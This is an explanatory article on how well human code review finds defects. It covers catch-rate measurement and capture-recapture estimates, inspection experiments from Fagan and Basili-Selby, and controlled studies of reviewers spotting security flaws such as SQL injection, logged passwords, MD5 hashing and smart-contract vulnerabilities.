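# How well human code review finds subtle defects in large software

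## What code review is and how its catch rate can be measured

In code review, people other than the author read a program's source code to find problems, either before or after the program goes into use. Source code is the text that programmers write in a language such as C or Java, which other software translates into instructions a computer can carry out. A large program has millions of lines, and its developers change some of them every day. Many companies and open-source projects (which publish their source code for anyone to read and reuse) require a second person to look at each change before it enters the shared code.

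Code review descends from the inspection, a formal procedure with assigned roles and a meeting that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in the 1970s. Today's version is lighter, with reviewers using a web page or desktop tool at a time that suits them, often in a different city from the author. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) surveyed and interviewed developers and managers at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*. The main motive for review was finding defects, but reviewers' comments concerned defects less than expected. Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team and keeps the code readable for whoever changes it next.

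### One change, from its author to its users

Reviewers today mostly read one change at a time. A change, also called a patch, a diff or a pull request, is a set of edits that a developer submits together. Suppose a developer at a photo-sharing service edits three files to let users add captions. Her new code sets aside memory for 64 characters and copies the user's caption into it. She tries it with a few captions, and it works.

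Greiler's *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast* describes the next steps at Google. The author runs static analysis, software that examines source code without running it and flags patterns that tend to cause trouble. She then sends the change to at least one reviewer, who reads the edits and comments on whatever looks wrong or unclear. The author answers each comment or alters the code, then uploads a new version. This may happen several times, and *Critique*, Google's review tool, is described as allowing as many rounds as the reviewers want. The review ends when the reviewer records an approval, which states that the change may go in. Google requires more than one kind of approval. Another engineer has to confirm that the code is appropriate and does what its author claims, and an owner of that part of the code has to agree that it is appropriate there. The author then adds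 the change to the shared code, and users receive it with the next release.

Code review takes developers' time and delays changes. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) cites surveys and project data in which developers spent an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes, and the median change waited about 24 hours for its approvals.

The caption code contains a defect, a mistake that makes a program behave wrongly under some condition. When a caption is longer than 64 characters, the program copies the surplus over whatever lies next in memory. This is a memory-safety error, meaning that the program reads or writes memory outside the area it should use. An attacker who chooses the surplus characters carefully may be able to take control of the program, so the defect is also a vulnerability, a defect that someone can exploit to do harm.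 If the developer also forgot to check that the person editing a caption owns the photo, that would be a logic bug, because the program would break a rule it should follow but would not crash or access memory it shouldn't.

This difference affects how people find such mistakes. Fuzzing, a form of automated testing, feeds a program many generated inputs and watches for crashes. It would probably trigger the overlong caption bug within minutes. It would most likely miss the missing ownership check, because nothing crashes when a stranger edits a caption. A human reviewer who asks who is allowed to make the edit has a better chance of finding that mistake.

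### The catch rate and its missing denominator

The catch rate is the share of existing defects that a reviewer or group of reviewers finds. The older literature calls it effectiveness. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) defines it this way and cites a literature review that put the average for inspections of code and design documents at 57%.

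The catch rate is the share of defects in the code that a reviewer finds. Counting the defects found is easy, but researchers can't tell from the review alone how many there were in total. A reviewer who reports six defects may have found six of seven or six of sixty. Researchers have three ways around this problem.

One way to measure the catch rate is to plant defects. Experimenters put known mistakes into the code, or leave in some they already know about, and count how many the reviewers report. If they plant 20 and the reviewers find 10, the catch rate for planted defects is 50%. The idea goes back to Harlan Mills in 1972, who also used it to estimate how many genuine defects the code contained. If testers found half of the planted defects and 15 genuine ones, the code originally had about 30 genuine ones. This estimate holds only if planted and genuine defects are equally hard to find.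 Later researchers objected that planted defects are much easier to find, as Briand, El-Emam and colleagues report in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001). Experimenters can reduce this problem by putting back mistakes that the original developers made, but the result still applies only to the kinds of defect they chose.

Another way to measure the catch rate is to compare the defects that review caught with those that surfaced once the software was in use. Suppose review catches 30 defects and users report 20 more over two years. The catch rate appears to be 60%. If another 25 turn up in the fifth year, it was at most 40%. The estimate can only fall as more defects surface, so it is an upper limit, and a loose one for defects without obvious symptoms. Heartbleed, a vulnerability in the OpenSSL encryption library, was in public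 code for two years before anyone reported it.

The remaining way needs neither planting nor waiting. It borrows from biologists who estimate how many animals live in an area by trapping some, marking and releasing them, then trapping again and seeing how many of the second catch carry a mark. According to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, the method reached software inspection in 1992. Two reviewers read the same code separately. Call the number of defects that the first finds n1, the number that the second finds n2, and the number that both find m. The estimate of the total is

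N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 defects and reviewer B finds 10, with 6 in common. B found half of A's 12 defects. If B also found half of all the defects, the total is twice B's 10, or 20 (12 × 10 / 6). Together they found 16 different defects (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain that neither found.

| | B found it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A found it** | 6 | 6 | 12 |
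| **A missed it** | 4 | 4 (estimated) | 8 |
| **Total** | 10 | 10 | 20 |

From the same table come the catch rates: 60% for A, 50% for B, and 80% for the pair.

### Why the overlap estimate comes out too low

If B found half of A's defects, we can conclude that B found half of all the defects only if A's are a fair sample of them. They usually aren't, because A found the ones that are easy to find, and B is likely to find those too.

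If the code in the example also holds 20 defects so obscure that neither reviewer can see them, A still finds 12 and B still finds 10, with 6 found by both. The formula still gives 20, but the true total is 40, so 24 defects remain unfound instead of 4. If each reviewer instead has a 10% chance of catching each obscure defect, then on average A finds 14, B finds 12, and the overlap is 6.2. This gives an estimate of 27, when the true total is 40.

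The general rule follows from a little algebra. Let p1 and p2 be the chances that the two reviewers find a given defect, and let these vary from defect to defect. For a large number of defects the formula gives roughly

N × (mean of p1 × mean of p2) / (mean of p1·p2)

If p1 and p2 rise and fall together, the mean of the product exceeds the product of the means, and the estimate falls below N. Reviewers who share training and habits will produce this pattern. Conferring also lowers the estimate, because it inflates the overlap. The estimate comes out too high if A looks only for memory-safety errors and B only for logic bugs, because their findings overlap very little.

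Tests on documents with known defect totals show that capture-recapture tends to underestimate. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method underestimated the number of faults left in a document, and they proposed a correction that first sorts the faults into classes. Briand and colleagues compared six estimators, some of which allow for defects of unequal difficulty, using data from professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The professionals had read requirements documents for a cash machine, a parking garage and satellite ground software, each with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates still tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the six estimators was accurate and stable enough for practical use, and with three, the one the researchers recommended was 27% too low in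 the median case. These documents were in plain English rather than code, but there is no obvious reason why obscure defects should be rarer in code.

A biased estimate may still be better than none. In simulations of two-person code inspections, El-Emam and Laitenberger found that a variant of the formula led to better decisions about whether to reinspect a document than the usual policy of never reinspecting. But an estimate that is too low is dangerous because it can lead a team to stop reading too early. Everyday review also rarely produces the data the formula needs. When the second reviewer can see the first one's comments, they have little reason to report the same defect again, so the overlap between their reports can't be used to estimate how many defects were missed.

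### Shares of comments are not catch rates

Because catch rates are hard to find, people often quote the share of review comments that point to possible defects instead. The usual source is *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, by Czerwonka and colleagues, which reports that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft indicate a possible defect, while at least half concern how easy the code will be to maintain. Since the 15% is a share of comments, it doesn't show that reviewers find 15% of the bugs or, as the title might suggest, hardly any.

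The 15% is the share of review comments that point to real defects, so it doesn't show what share of the defects reviewers catch. With 15 such comments out of 100, reviewers would have caught every defect in code that held 15, but only a tenth of those in code that held 150. A team could also double the 15% by no longer commenting on naming, without finding any more defects.

Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a blog post written in reply, illustrates the point with smoking: only about 15% of smokers get lung cancer, yet smoking causes more than 80% of lung cancer cases. The post also argues that if the reviews averaged four comments each, more than half of them would have received a comment about a defect. That estimate is slightly high. If 15% of comments are about defects, four comments per review would average 0.6 defect comments, but some reviews would get two or three.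 If comments about defects were spread at random, about 48% of reviews would get at least one. Even so, the paper's title would hardly fit a practice that turned up a possible defect in nearly half of changes. The paper's text is more careful, saying that reviews "often" fail to find defects serious enough to block a change. It doesn't count the defects that reviews missed, so it can't establish how well they find defects.

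A more detailed study can be misread in the same way. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, examined nine reviews at a company that makes engineering design software and 23 reviews by groups of students. Mäntylä observed and recorded the company's review meetings and classified each finding. The company's reviews found 388 defects and the students' reviews found 371. About 75% of the findings concerned confusing names, missing comments, duplicated code and clumsy structure, which did not affect the software's visible behavior.

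That figure depends on how the study defined a defect and on the testing done before the review. Mäntylä and Lassenius counted anything the review team agreed was a departure from quality. They point out that other researchers count only incorrect code, or only code that makes the program fail. Under either definition, most of the 759 findings would not count as defects. The programmers had also tested their code before the review, which removed many of the mistakes that show up when a program runs. The figure therefore describes what reviewers discuss once the obvious failures have been removed. At the company, about a fifth of the findings were functional defects, or eight to ten per review, in code that its author believed was working. Nobody knows how many more the reviewers missed, because nobody knew how many the code contained.

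### Misread code and unread code

A defect can survive code review because someone read the code and missed it, or because nobody read the code. A catch rate from an experiment covers only the first case, because the experimenter makes sure that people read the code. In a working project, the overall catch rate is the rate for carefully read code multiplied by the share of code that reviewers read carefully. If reviewers catch 60% of the defects in code they read carefully, but read only half of the code that way, they find 30% overall. Better training or a better checklist helps reviewers catch more defects in the code they read. Increasing the share they read carefully requires more reading time or a different choice of what to read.

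Project records don't reliably show whether a reviewer read a given line of code. An approval shows that someone agreed to a change, but they may not have read all of it. Czerwonka and colleagues found that the proportion of useful comments drops once a change touches 20 or more files. That drop is equally consistent with reviewers skimming and with large changes being harder to understand. Code that entered a project before the project required review may have had no second reader.

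The best-known claim about review concerns the first reason. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system, Raymond (1997) wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. The chapter *Release Early, Release Often* gives a longer version: with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will soon pin down almost every problem, and somebody will find the fix obvious. Raymond reasoned that people bring different habits and tools, so a defect that is hard for one person may be easy for another.

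This claim is that enough readers together will catch defects that individuals miss, and it applies only to code that people read. Arithmetic supports it up to a point. If each reader independently has a 30% chance of spotting a defect, ten readers will catch it 97% of the time. If the chance is 1%, ten readers will catch it about 10% of the time, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. Adding readers doesn't help find defects in a blind spot they all share, which is also why the overlap estimate fails on defects that are hard for everyone to find.

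Many of Raymond's "eyeballs" belong to users who find bugs by running the program and reporting failures, rather than by reading its code. He holds that more users find more bugs because they stress the program in more ways. Torvalds, whom he quotes, thought that finding a problem was harder than understanding it. But ordinary users have nothing to report if a vulnerability causes no visible failure until an attacker sends a particular input. Raymond's own evidence was that Linux ran for months or years without crashing, which a system can do even if it contains many such vulnerabilities.

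## Experiments on inspection and code reading

Experiments on how many defects people miss in the code they read have mostly used programs short enough to finish in an afternoon. Claims about what reviewers catch, including claims about much larger systems, usually start from the figures these experiments produced.

### Fagan's inspection at IBM

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes the inspection procedure that Fagan introduced, which specifies who reads the code, how fast they read it and what happens to every defect they find. A team of about four people inspects the design before anyone writes code, and inspects the code once it compiles without errors. The team consists of the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, who is a specially trained programmer, preferably from an unrelated project.

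Each team member first studies the material alone, at about 125 lines of code an hour. Fagan wanted members to understand the program while preparing and expected them to find few defects. They also study a ranking of the defect types found in recent inspections and a checklist of clues to each type. The team then meets, and a reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the program aloud at about 150 lines an hour, covering every branch at least once. The others ask questions until they recognize a defect. The moderator notes its type and severity, and the reading continues because the team leaves fixes for later. No session should last more than two hours, since Fagan had seen most teams find less after that. The coder then fixes everything on the moderator's list. If the fixes change more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

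Fagan measured the catch rate, which he called "error detection efficiency". His best-known figure, 82%, comes from a single program of 4,439 statements in the programming language COBOL, which two programmers wrote at the insurer Aetna in 1975. The design and code inspections together found 38 defects per thousand statements. Unit testing, in which programmers run each part of a program separately, found another 8. Acceptance testing and six months of use found no more, so the inspections had caught 38 of every 46 known defects.

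The 82% figure is an upper limit because later discoveries could only raise the total number of defects. It also includes defects that the team found in the design, before there was any code to read, so code inspection alone found a smaller share. In a systems-programming project at IBM, the two inspections together found about two-thirds of all the errors reported during development. Fagan cautioned that IBM's operating-system results depended on many factors and couldn't represent every situation.

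### Reading against testing

A controlled experiment gives many people the same code with the same known defects, so researchers know the total without waiting for defects to surface. Myers (1978), in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, had 59 highly experienced professionals look for the errors in one small program using seven different methods. Group review of the code worked as well as the methods that ran the program. The best results came from pairs who tested the program independently and then pooled their findings. Results also varied enormously between individuals.

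*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) gives the most detailed figures. The 74 participants were 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, who averaged ten years' experience. The four programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 defects in total. Programmers had made most of these defects while writing the programs, and the researchers added others. One program, a text formatter, and most of its defects came from Myers's article.

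Each participant worked on three programs and used a different method on each:

- In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined the pieces into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification, the document stating what the program should do. They never ran the program.
- In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification, ran the program and checked the output.
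- In structural testing, they chose inputs that would make the program execute every statement, and then compared the output with the specification.

Every participant used every method, so no method could do better just because more skilled people used it. All members of a group also worked on the same program on the same day, so nobody could tell others about its defects before they had seen it.

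The participants found half of the defects on average. Code readers found 54%, functional testers 55% and structural testers 41%. Reading worked best for the professionals, who found 5.1 defects per program that way, compared with 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. They also found defects faster by reading, at 3.3 an hour compared with about 1.8 for either kind of testing. They had expected functional testing to be the most effective. In one student group, reading tied with functional testing, and in the other, the three methods did not differ significantly.

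Results from other experiments also conflict on the ranking. Basili and Selby report that Hetzel had found reading inferior to functional testing, while Myers found no difference in effectiveness but calculated that reviews cost more per defect found. Basili and Selby note that those experiments used other ways of reading, which may explain the disagreement. The finding that a careful individual misses a large share of the defects is better supported. The 50% in this experiment is close to the 57% average from the literature review that El-Emam and Laitenberger cited, although that average also covers team inspections and design documents.

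The average also hides a lot. In single sessions, participants found anything from none of the defects to all of them. Some of that spread came from the programs, as the professionals' results show when the three methods are taken together:

| Program | Lines | Defects | Average number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List-handling routines | 147 | 7 | 5.2 | 75% |
| Text formatter | 169 | 9 | 4.2 | 47% |
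| Bibliography database | 365 | 12 | 3.4 | 28% |

The longest program had the lowest catch rate, even though the professionals spent the most time on it. Three programs are too few to establish a rule about length, and they also differed in other ways. Six of the seven defects in the list routines seem to come from one misunderstanding about where a list ends. A reader who understood that mistake could find several defects at once, which probably raised the catch rate for those routines.

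Years of professional work explained only about 5% of the variation in how many defects people found (a correlation of 0.22). The most expert professionals found 5.0 defects per program, compared with 4.2 for the intermediate group and 3.9 for the juniors. Choosing the most senior reviewer therefore only modestly improves the chance of finding a defect.

Reviewers also underestimated how much they had missed. The professionals thought they had found 75% of the defects but had found 50%. Code readers' estimates correlated most strongly with their actual scores (0.79), while functional testers' estimates had no significant correlation with theirs. The correlation means that code readers who thought they had done better usually had, but nearly all of them could still have guessed too high.

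### The defects that readers missed

Basili and Selby sorted the defects by kind. Code readers found 71% of the wrong calculations and 65% of the mistakes in setting initial values. They found only 47% of interface defects, which arise when one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another. Functional testers found 31% of these, and structural testers found 25%. Code readers found 43% of control defects, which send the program down the wrong path, while functional testers found 67%.

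Readers found only 21% of the data defects, which involve the wrong use of a data structure. There were just three such defects, so the percentage is uncertain. In one of them, a 365-line bibliography database program never checked whether it had more references or words than it could store. Missing checks of this sort are a common source of memory-safety errors.

Readers found 56% of the omissions and 54% of the incorrect code, even though an omission leaves no wrong line to look at. The specification probably helped them find omissions. It stated, for example, that a list could hold at most five elements, so a reader could check that limit against the routine that accepted a sixth. Readers of working software often have no such statement to check the code against.

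Testers still missed defects when they ran the programs. With the inputs they chose, 68% of the defects showed up as wrong output, and the testers reported only 70% of those.

### More reviewers, meetings and checklists

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large Scale*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) found that adding reviewers did not significantly change how well inspections found defects. They studied a live project at Lucent Technologies, where developers carried out 88 inspections of a new compiler over 18 months. The researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each inspection team. They also varied whether one team or two inspected the code, and whether the code's author had to fix the first team's findings before the second team began. These two choices made no significant difference to defect detection either, but some combinations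 of the three made inspections take much longer.

This result seems to conflict with Myers's finding about pairs and with the arithmetic behind Linus's law. The Lucent reviewers often reported completely separate sets of defects, which suggests that they noticed different things. The capture-recapture formula divides by zero when there is no overlap, so the researchers stopped using it to estimate the total number of defects. Instead, they compared defects found per thousand lines, a measure they called inaccurate, and assumed that every piece of code had about the same density of defects. Differences between pieces of code could easily have hidden a benefit from larger teams, so the experiment is weak evidence that extra readers add nothing. It is better evidence that any benefit is too small or unreliable to show up in ordinary work.

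Later measurements suggest that individuals find most defects before the inspection meeting, whereas Fagan expected the team to find most of them during it. Porter and colleagues cite a study by Votta of 50 industrial design inspections, in which only about 5% of the defects first came up in the meeting. Humphrey estimated 25%. An experiment in which graduate students inspected requirements documents agreed with Votta's figure. It also found that these gains were offset by defects that reviewers noticed while preparing but never reported at the meeting. Part of the disagreement with Fagan may arise because he told people to use their preparation to understand the program, whereas the later procedures told them to look for defects.

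Fagan also held that people have to be taught or prompted to find errors effectively, so he used checklists. Hatton (2008), in *Testing the Value of Checklists in Code Inspections*, compared inspections by industrial engineers with and without checklists and found no evidence that they made a significant difference. A checklist would add little if engineers already look for most of the defects in the code, so this result doesn't settle whether one would help them find a rare defect they would otherwise never think of.

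In later work on why inspections vary so much, Porter and Siy concluded that better techniques for detecting defects would improve inspections more than better process structures. The experiments broadly support this conclusion, since changing how people were organized made little measurable difference at Lucent, while the professionals at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation did best when they used a systematic reading technique.

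### Reading pace and change size

Advice to review slowly and in small pieces is much older than the evidence for it. Fagan's pace of 125 to 150 lines an hour was a planning figure for systems programming, and he called it conservative. The Aetna team, with its 82% detection rate, covered 539 statements an hour in its code inspection meetings. Aetna's program was a different kind of software, so this doesn't show that fast reading is safe, but Fagan's most successful case can't serve as evidence for his slower pace.

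The best-known figures on change size come from a study of reviews at Cisco published by SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. Reviewers reported fewer defects per thousand lines when the change was larger or when they read faster. This fits the idea that hurried or overloaded reviewers miss more, but the number of defects present was unknown. Large changes may contain more routine code, with fewer defects to find, and reviewers may read faster when the code is simple.

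Basili and Selby did know how many defects their programs contained. The professionals in their study spent an average of 2.75 hours on each program, or about 80 lines an hour, and still missed half of the defects. The time people took did not correlate with the number of defects they found. This may understate the value of time, because participants chose their own pace, harder programs took longer, and slow readers may have been struggling. A fair test would randomly assign different reading times for the same code with the same defects.

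Even if slow reading does help, it takes a lot of time. At Fagan's rates, a team of four needs about 59 person-hours to prepare for and discuss a thousand lines. A system of five million lines would take some 290,000 person-hours, or about 160 years of work for one person, not counting the time to fix defects. Teams that inspect at this pace therefore have to concentrate on new and changed code.

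### From a few hundred lines to a few million

The short programs in these experiments can be close in size to the code covered by a real inspection. Porter and colleagues describe Lucent's software for telephone exchanges, which had about five million lines. A typical release added or changed half a million lines and could require 1,500 inspections, an average of about 330 lines each. The longest program in Basili and Selby's experiment had 365 lines. Detection rates from the laboratory may therefore be a reasonable guide to how often reviewers find ordinary mistakes that they can recognize from the change alone.

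The comparison does not hold for defects that depend on code elsewhere. Readers of the 365-line program had all of its code in front of them, whereas a 330-line change at Lucent might affect almost five million other lines. Even in programs with three to nine routines, readers caught fewer than half of the interface defects. None of the experiments measured how well reviewers find a defect when the wrong assumption is in a file they never open.

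The defects were also common, and the readers knew they were there. Basili and Selby's programs had about one defect for every 24 lines. Software that people have tested and used for years should have far fewer, and its reviewers will often read for hours without finding anything. Every defect in the experiment would produce a wrong output for some input that a tester could choose, and participants could look up the right output in the specification. A subtle vulnerability may appear only when the program is in an unusual state and receives an input that no specification covers.

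Other differences could make review on a working project more effective than in the experiments. The programs had no comments, which Basili and Selby called a worst case for code readers, and the participants had never seen the code before. Reviewers on a working project may know their code well and can ask the author what a line is for. That knowledge could raise their catch rate above 50% for everyday mistakes. It helps less when the mistake is in an assumption that the author and the reviewer share.

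## Experiments in which developers reviewed code with known security flaws

The missing ownership check at the photo-sharing service causes no problems when users edit only their own captions, so a reviewer who asks only whether the code works may well approve it. Several groups of researchers have given developers small pieces of code with known flaws like this and counted how many the developers noticed.

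### Seven flaws in one web application

In an experiment published in 2013, six researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security problems. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three kinds. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker post text that other visitors' browsers run as a program. Cross-site request forgery lets a hostile website send commands to another site in the name of a visitor logged in there. SQL injection lets an attacker change the instructions a program sends to its database.

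None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. The more experienced ones weren't necessarily more accurate or effective, which fits the weak link Basili and Selby found between experience and catch rate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the difference between reviewers may therefore come from how readily they report a suspected flaw, and a team that picks the reviewers who find the most vulnerabilities will probably have more false alarms to check.

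*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) cites the 2013 researchers' view that manual review could be expensive and impractical because it takes several reviewers to find a vulnerability. The 30 developers in the 2013 study had also been told what to look for, which people reviewing everyday changes usually are not.

### A textbook flaw and a less familiar one

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested reviewers who had no reason to think about security. Their 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, knew only that the researchers wanted to improve code review. Each person reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines that let a company manage its employees' vacations. The researchers made two versions of the change, each with a different vulnerability, and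 assigned them at random.

In the version that 80 people received, the program looks up an employee by assembling a database query from pieces of text. It puts whatever ID it has received between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='` + ID + `'`

If the ID is 1042, the database returns that employee's record. An attacker can instead enter `' or '1'='1`. The first quotation mark closes the ID early, and the database treats the rest as part of its instructions. It then searches for employees whose ID is blank or for whom 1 equals 1, which matches every employee. This is SQL injection, one of the best-known vulnerabilities.

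The other 66 people received a version with a mistake in arithmetic. In the code Braz and colleagues print, the program calculates the price of extra vacation days by multiplying the number of days by the employee's seniority figure and then by 10. It accepts a negative number of days. If the seniority figure is 2, an employee who buys minus five days owes minus 100, so the company pays them.

Both flaws have the same cause, which is that the program uses what it receives without checking it. Both were also visible in the changed code. Yet 52 of the 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, and only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the negative quantity. (The paper's text prints 18%, but 14 of 66 is 21%.)

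Braz and colleagues describe the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found than the other flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. The SQL injection was found by 52 of 80 developers (65%) and the other flaw by 14 of 66 (21%), so the catch rate was about three times as high.

The low figure for this unfamiliar way to cheat doesn't seem to come from careless reading, because reviewers found an ordinary bug about as often as expected. The researchers had planted that bug in both versions of the code, and it appears only in an unusual case. Of the reviewers whose version contained the negative quantity, 56% found the ordinary bug. Over the whole experiment 52% did, close to the 50% that Basili and Selby's participants averaged.

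Developers who found the SQL injection mostly said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. Those who found the negative-quantity flaw more often credited a habit, such as always checking what users can enter. In the statistical analysis, developers did better if they considered vulnerabilities when writing their own code and if they reviewed code often. Years of professional experience made no significant difference.

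### A warning that something is there

After the first review, the researchers told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited anyone who hadn't found it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Negative quantity |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers** | 80 | 66 |
| **Found it before the warning** | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| **Found it after the warning** | 13 of the remaining 28 (46%) | 7 of the remaining 52 (13%) |
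| **Never found it** | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Some of the 20 people who succeeded after the warning said they had been checking for correctness or good programming practice and needed a reminder to think about security. They evidently had the knowledge but weren't using it. A few had noticed the SQL injection the first time but weren't sure enough to report it.

Sixty people never found their flaw, even though they knew there was one in the roughly 140 lines they reviewed. Those who missed the SQL injection most often said that they lacked knowledge or experience. Those who missed the flaw involving a negative quantity said that they hadn't paid enough attention or had concentrated on other aspects of the code. Eight people mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability and may have stopped looking once they found it.

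The design makes it hard to tell how much the warning itself helped, because every participant who looked again also had more time and had just answered a series of questions about security. A fair comparison would need a group that looked again without a warning. Nobody found the ordinary bug on the second look, which could mean either that extra time alone didn't help much or that the security warning drew attention away from other defects.

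### Asking for a security review from the start

In their next experiment, reported in *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues avoided this problem by giving groups of participants different instructions before they began. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered new users of a website. One group had no special instructions. A second group knew that the researchers were interested in security problems and received a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups had the second group's instructions plus a checklist.

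The code contained two vulnerabilities. When the program failed to save a new user, it wrote the failed database query to a log file, including the user's email address and password data. Anyone who could read the log, such as a support technician or an intruder, could then read those details. (The researchers describe the password as unencrypted, although the code they print scrambles it first.)

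The other flaw was the program's method of scrambling passwords. A careful website stores only the output of a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse, so that a thief who copies the database doesn't get the passwords themselves. The program used MD5, a hash function designed to be fast, so an attacker can run huge numbers of guessed passwords through it and see which outputs match. To catch the flaw, a reviewer only had to see the name MD5 in the code and know that it was no longer safe.

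| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password data | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| **Look for security problems** | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| **The same, with a 22-item checklist** | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| **The same, with a 7-item checklist** | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Across the three groups that knew to look for security problems, 46% found the logged password data and 62% found the MD5 flaw. In these groups, 84 of 117 people (72%) found at least one of the two flaws, compared with 8 of the 33 people without instructions (24%), so the catch rate tripled. Braz and colleagues describe people in the three groups as eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is also a ratio of odds. Tripling the catch rate is still a very large effect for one request, and because the researchers assigned the groups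 at random, neither a second look nor extra skill easily explains it.

The experiment gives good evidence that prompting reviewers with the kind of problem to look for helps them find it. Even so, 33 of the 117 prompted reviewers (28%) found neither flaw. Many who missed the MD5 flaw didn't know that MD5 was unsafe, and one had judged it a good choice.

Neither checklist produced a significant improvement over the plain instruction, even though both included items that pointed to the two flaws and the software warned people who left items unanswered. The researchers took the longer checklist from a 78-item list by OWASP, an organization that publishes security guidance, and cut the shorter one to the seven items that applied to this change.

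Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 said it helped, for instance by leading them to recheck a line they had passed over. Others had already found the flaws, read the list only after finishing, or lacked the knowledge to answer its questions. For example, asking whether the hash function is strong enough is of little help to a reviewer who wrongly believes that MD5 is secure.

With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 10 or 20 percentage points, so it doesn't show that checklists are useless. But its result is consistent with Hatton's comparison among industrial engineers, and its checklist matched the code far better than any list a team is likely to have.

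### What reviewers look for when nobody mentions security

The gap between 3% and 46% matters only if ordinary reviewers resemble the group without instructions. Braz and Bacchelli interviewed ten professional developers and surveyed 182 code reviewers, again without revealing at first that security was the subject. When an open question asked what kinds of issues they focused on, nine of the 182 mentioned security. After Braz and Bacchelli brought up security, 111 said they always considered it.

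Nine is probably too low, because some people who answered "bugs" may have had vulnerabilities in mind, and 111 is probably too high, because people who have just been asked about security are unlikely to admit to ignoring it. The experiment without instructions suggests that the true number is closer to nine, at least for problems like a password in a log.

One reason suggested by the interviews is that seven of the ten developers assumed another team or another part of the software took care of security. A front-end developer thought security was more a matter for the back end, where the data is. A back-end developer said he had no expertise in checking the front end. Even the one interviewee with a security background said he didn't worry much, because he supposed another part of the system had already dealt with it.

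Such assumptions can be correct, and dividing the work is sensible when someone else is actually doing the rest. But only 21 of the survey's 182 respondents said that security experts reviewed their changes, while 105 said that their main application was security-sensitive. A check goes undone if every developer assumes that someone else is doing it.

### Flaws in programs that handle money

Andreina, Giesen and colleagues (2024), in *Defying the Odds*, ran a similar experiment with 35 developers for Solana, a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers. Programs called smart contracts run on it and move money according to their code. The researchers cite a $325 million theft that a missing check in a smart contract made possible.

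The participants had 90 minutes to review three files of between 60 and 140 lines, which together formed a small marketplace. The researchers didn't mention security, and they added distractions such as poor variable names. Each file contained one common type of vulnerability:

- One file checked that an item belonged to a certain user, but not that this user had signed the request. An attacker could accept a bad offer on someone else's behalf and take the item.
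- Another file multiplied the amount to send by the number of recipients, then checked that the sender had enough. The largest number it could store was one less than 2^64. If an attacker sent 2^63 tokens to each of two accounts, the total wrapped around to zero, and any balance covers zero.
- The remaining file asked a partner's program for the value of a coupon, but let the user choose which program to ask. An attacker could supply one that reported a coupon worth millions.

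None of the 35 developers found all the vulnerabilities, and Andreina and colleagues judged that 83% were likely to release a vulnerable contract.

They then built a tool to look for the coupon type of flaw, one of the hardest for the developers to detect, in all 6,324 contracts running on Solana. It flagged 14, or 0.2%. The researchers think the number is low largely because more than 88% of the contracts used Anchor, a framework of ready-made code that checks owners and signatures automatically.

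A catch rate alone therefore doesn't predict how many flaws will reach users, because reviewers can be poor at finding a mistake that authors seldom have the chance to make. The scan covered only one type of flaw, though, and the tool may have missed some instances of it.

### What more reviewers would add

The arithmetic behind Linus's law shows how much extra reviewers could help with flaws like these. If each of n reviewers independently has a chance p of finding a flaw, all of them miss it with a chance of (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

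1 − (1 − p)^n

Applied to the catch rates from the two Braz experiments, the formula gives these results:

| Flaw and instructions | One reviewer | Three | Ten | Needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logged password data, no instructions** | 3% | 9% | 26% | 99 |
| **Negative quantity, no instructions** | 21% | 51% | 91% | 13 |
| **Logged password data, told to look for security problems** | 46% | 84% | 99.8% | 5 |
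| **SQL injection, no instructions** | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% | 3 |

By these figures, one reviewer who is looking for security problems is about as likely to find the logged password data as a group of 20 who are not, and telling reviewers what to look for takes far less staff time than adding 19 people.

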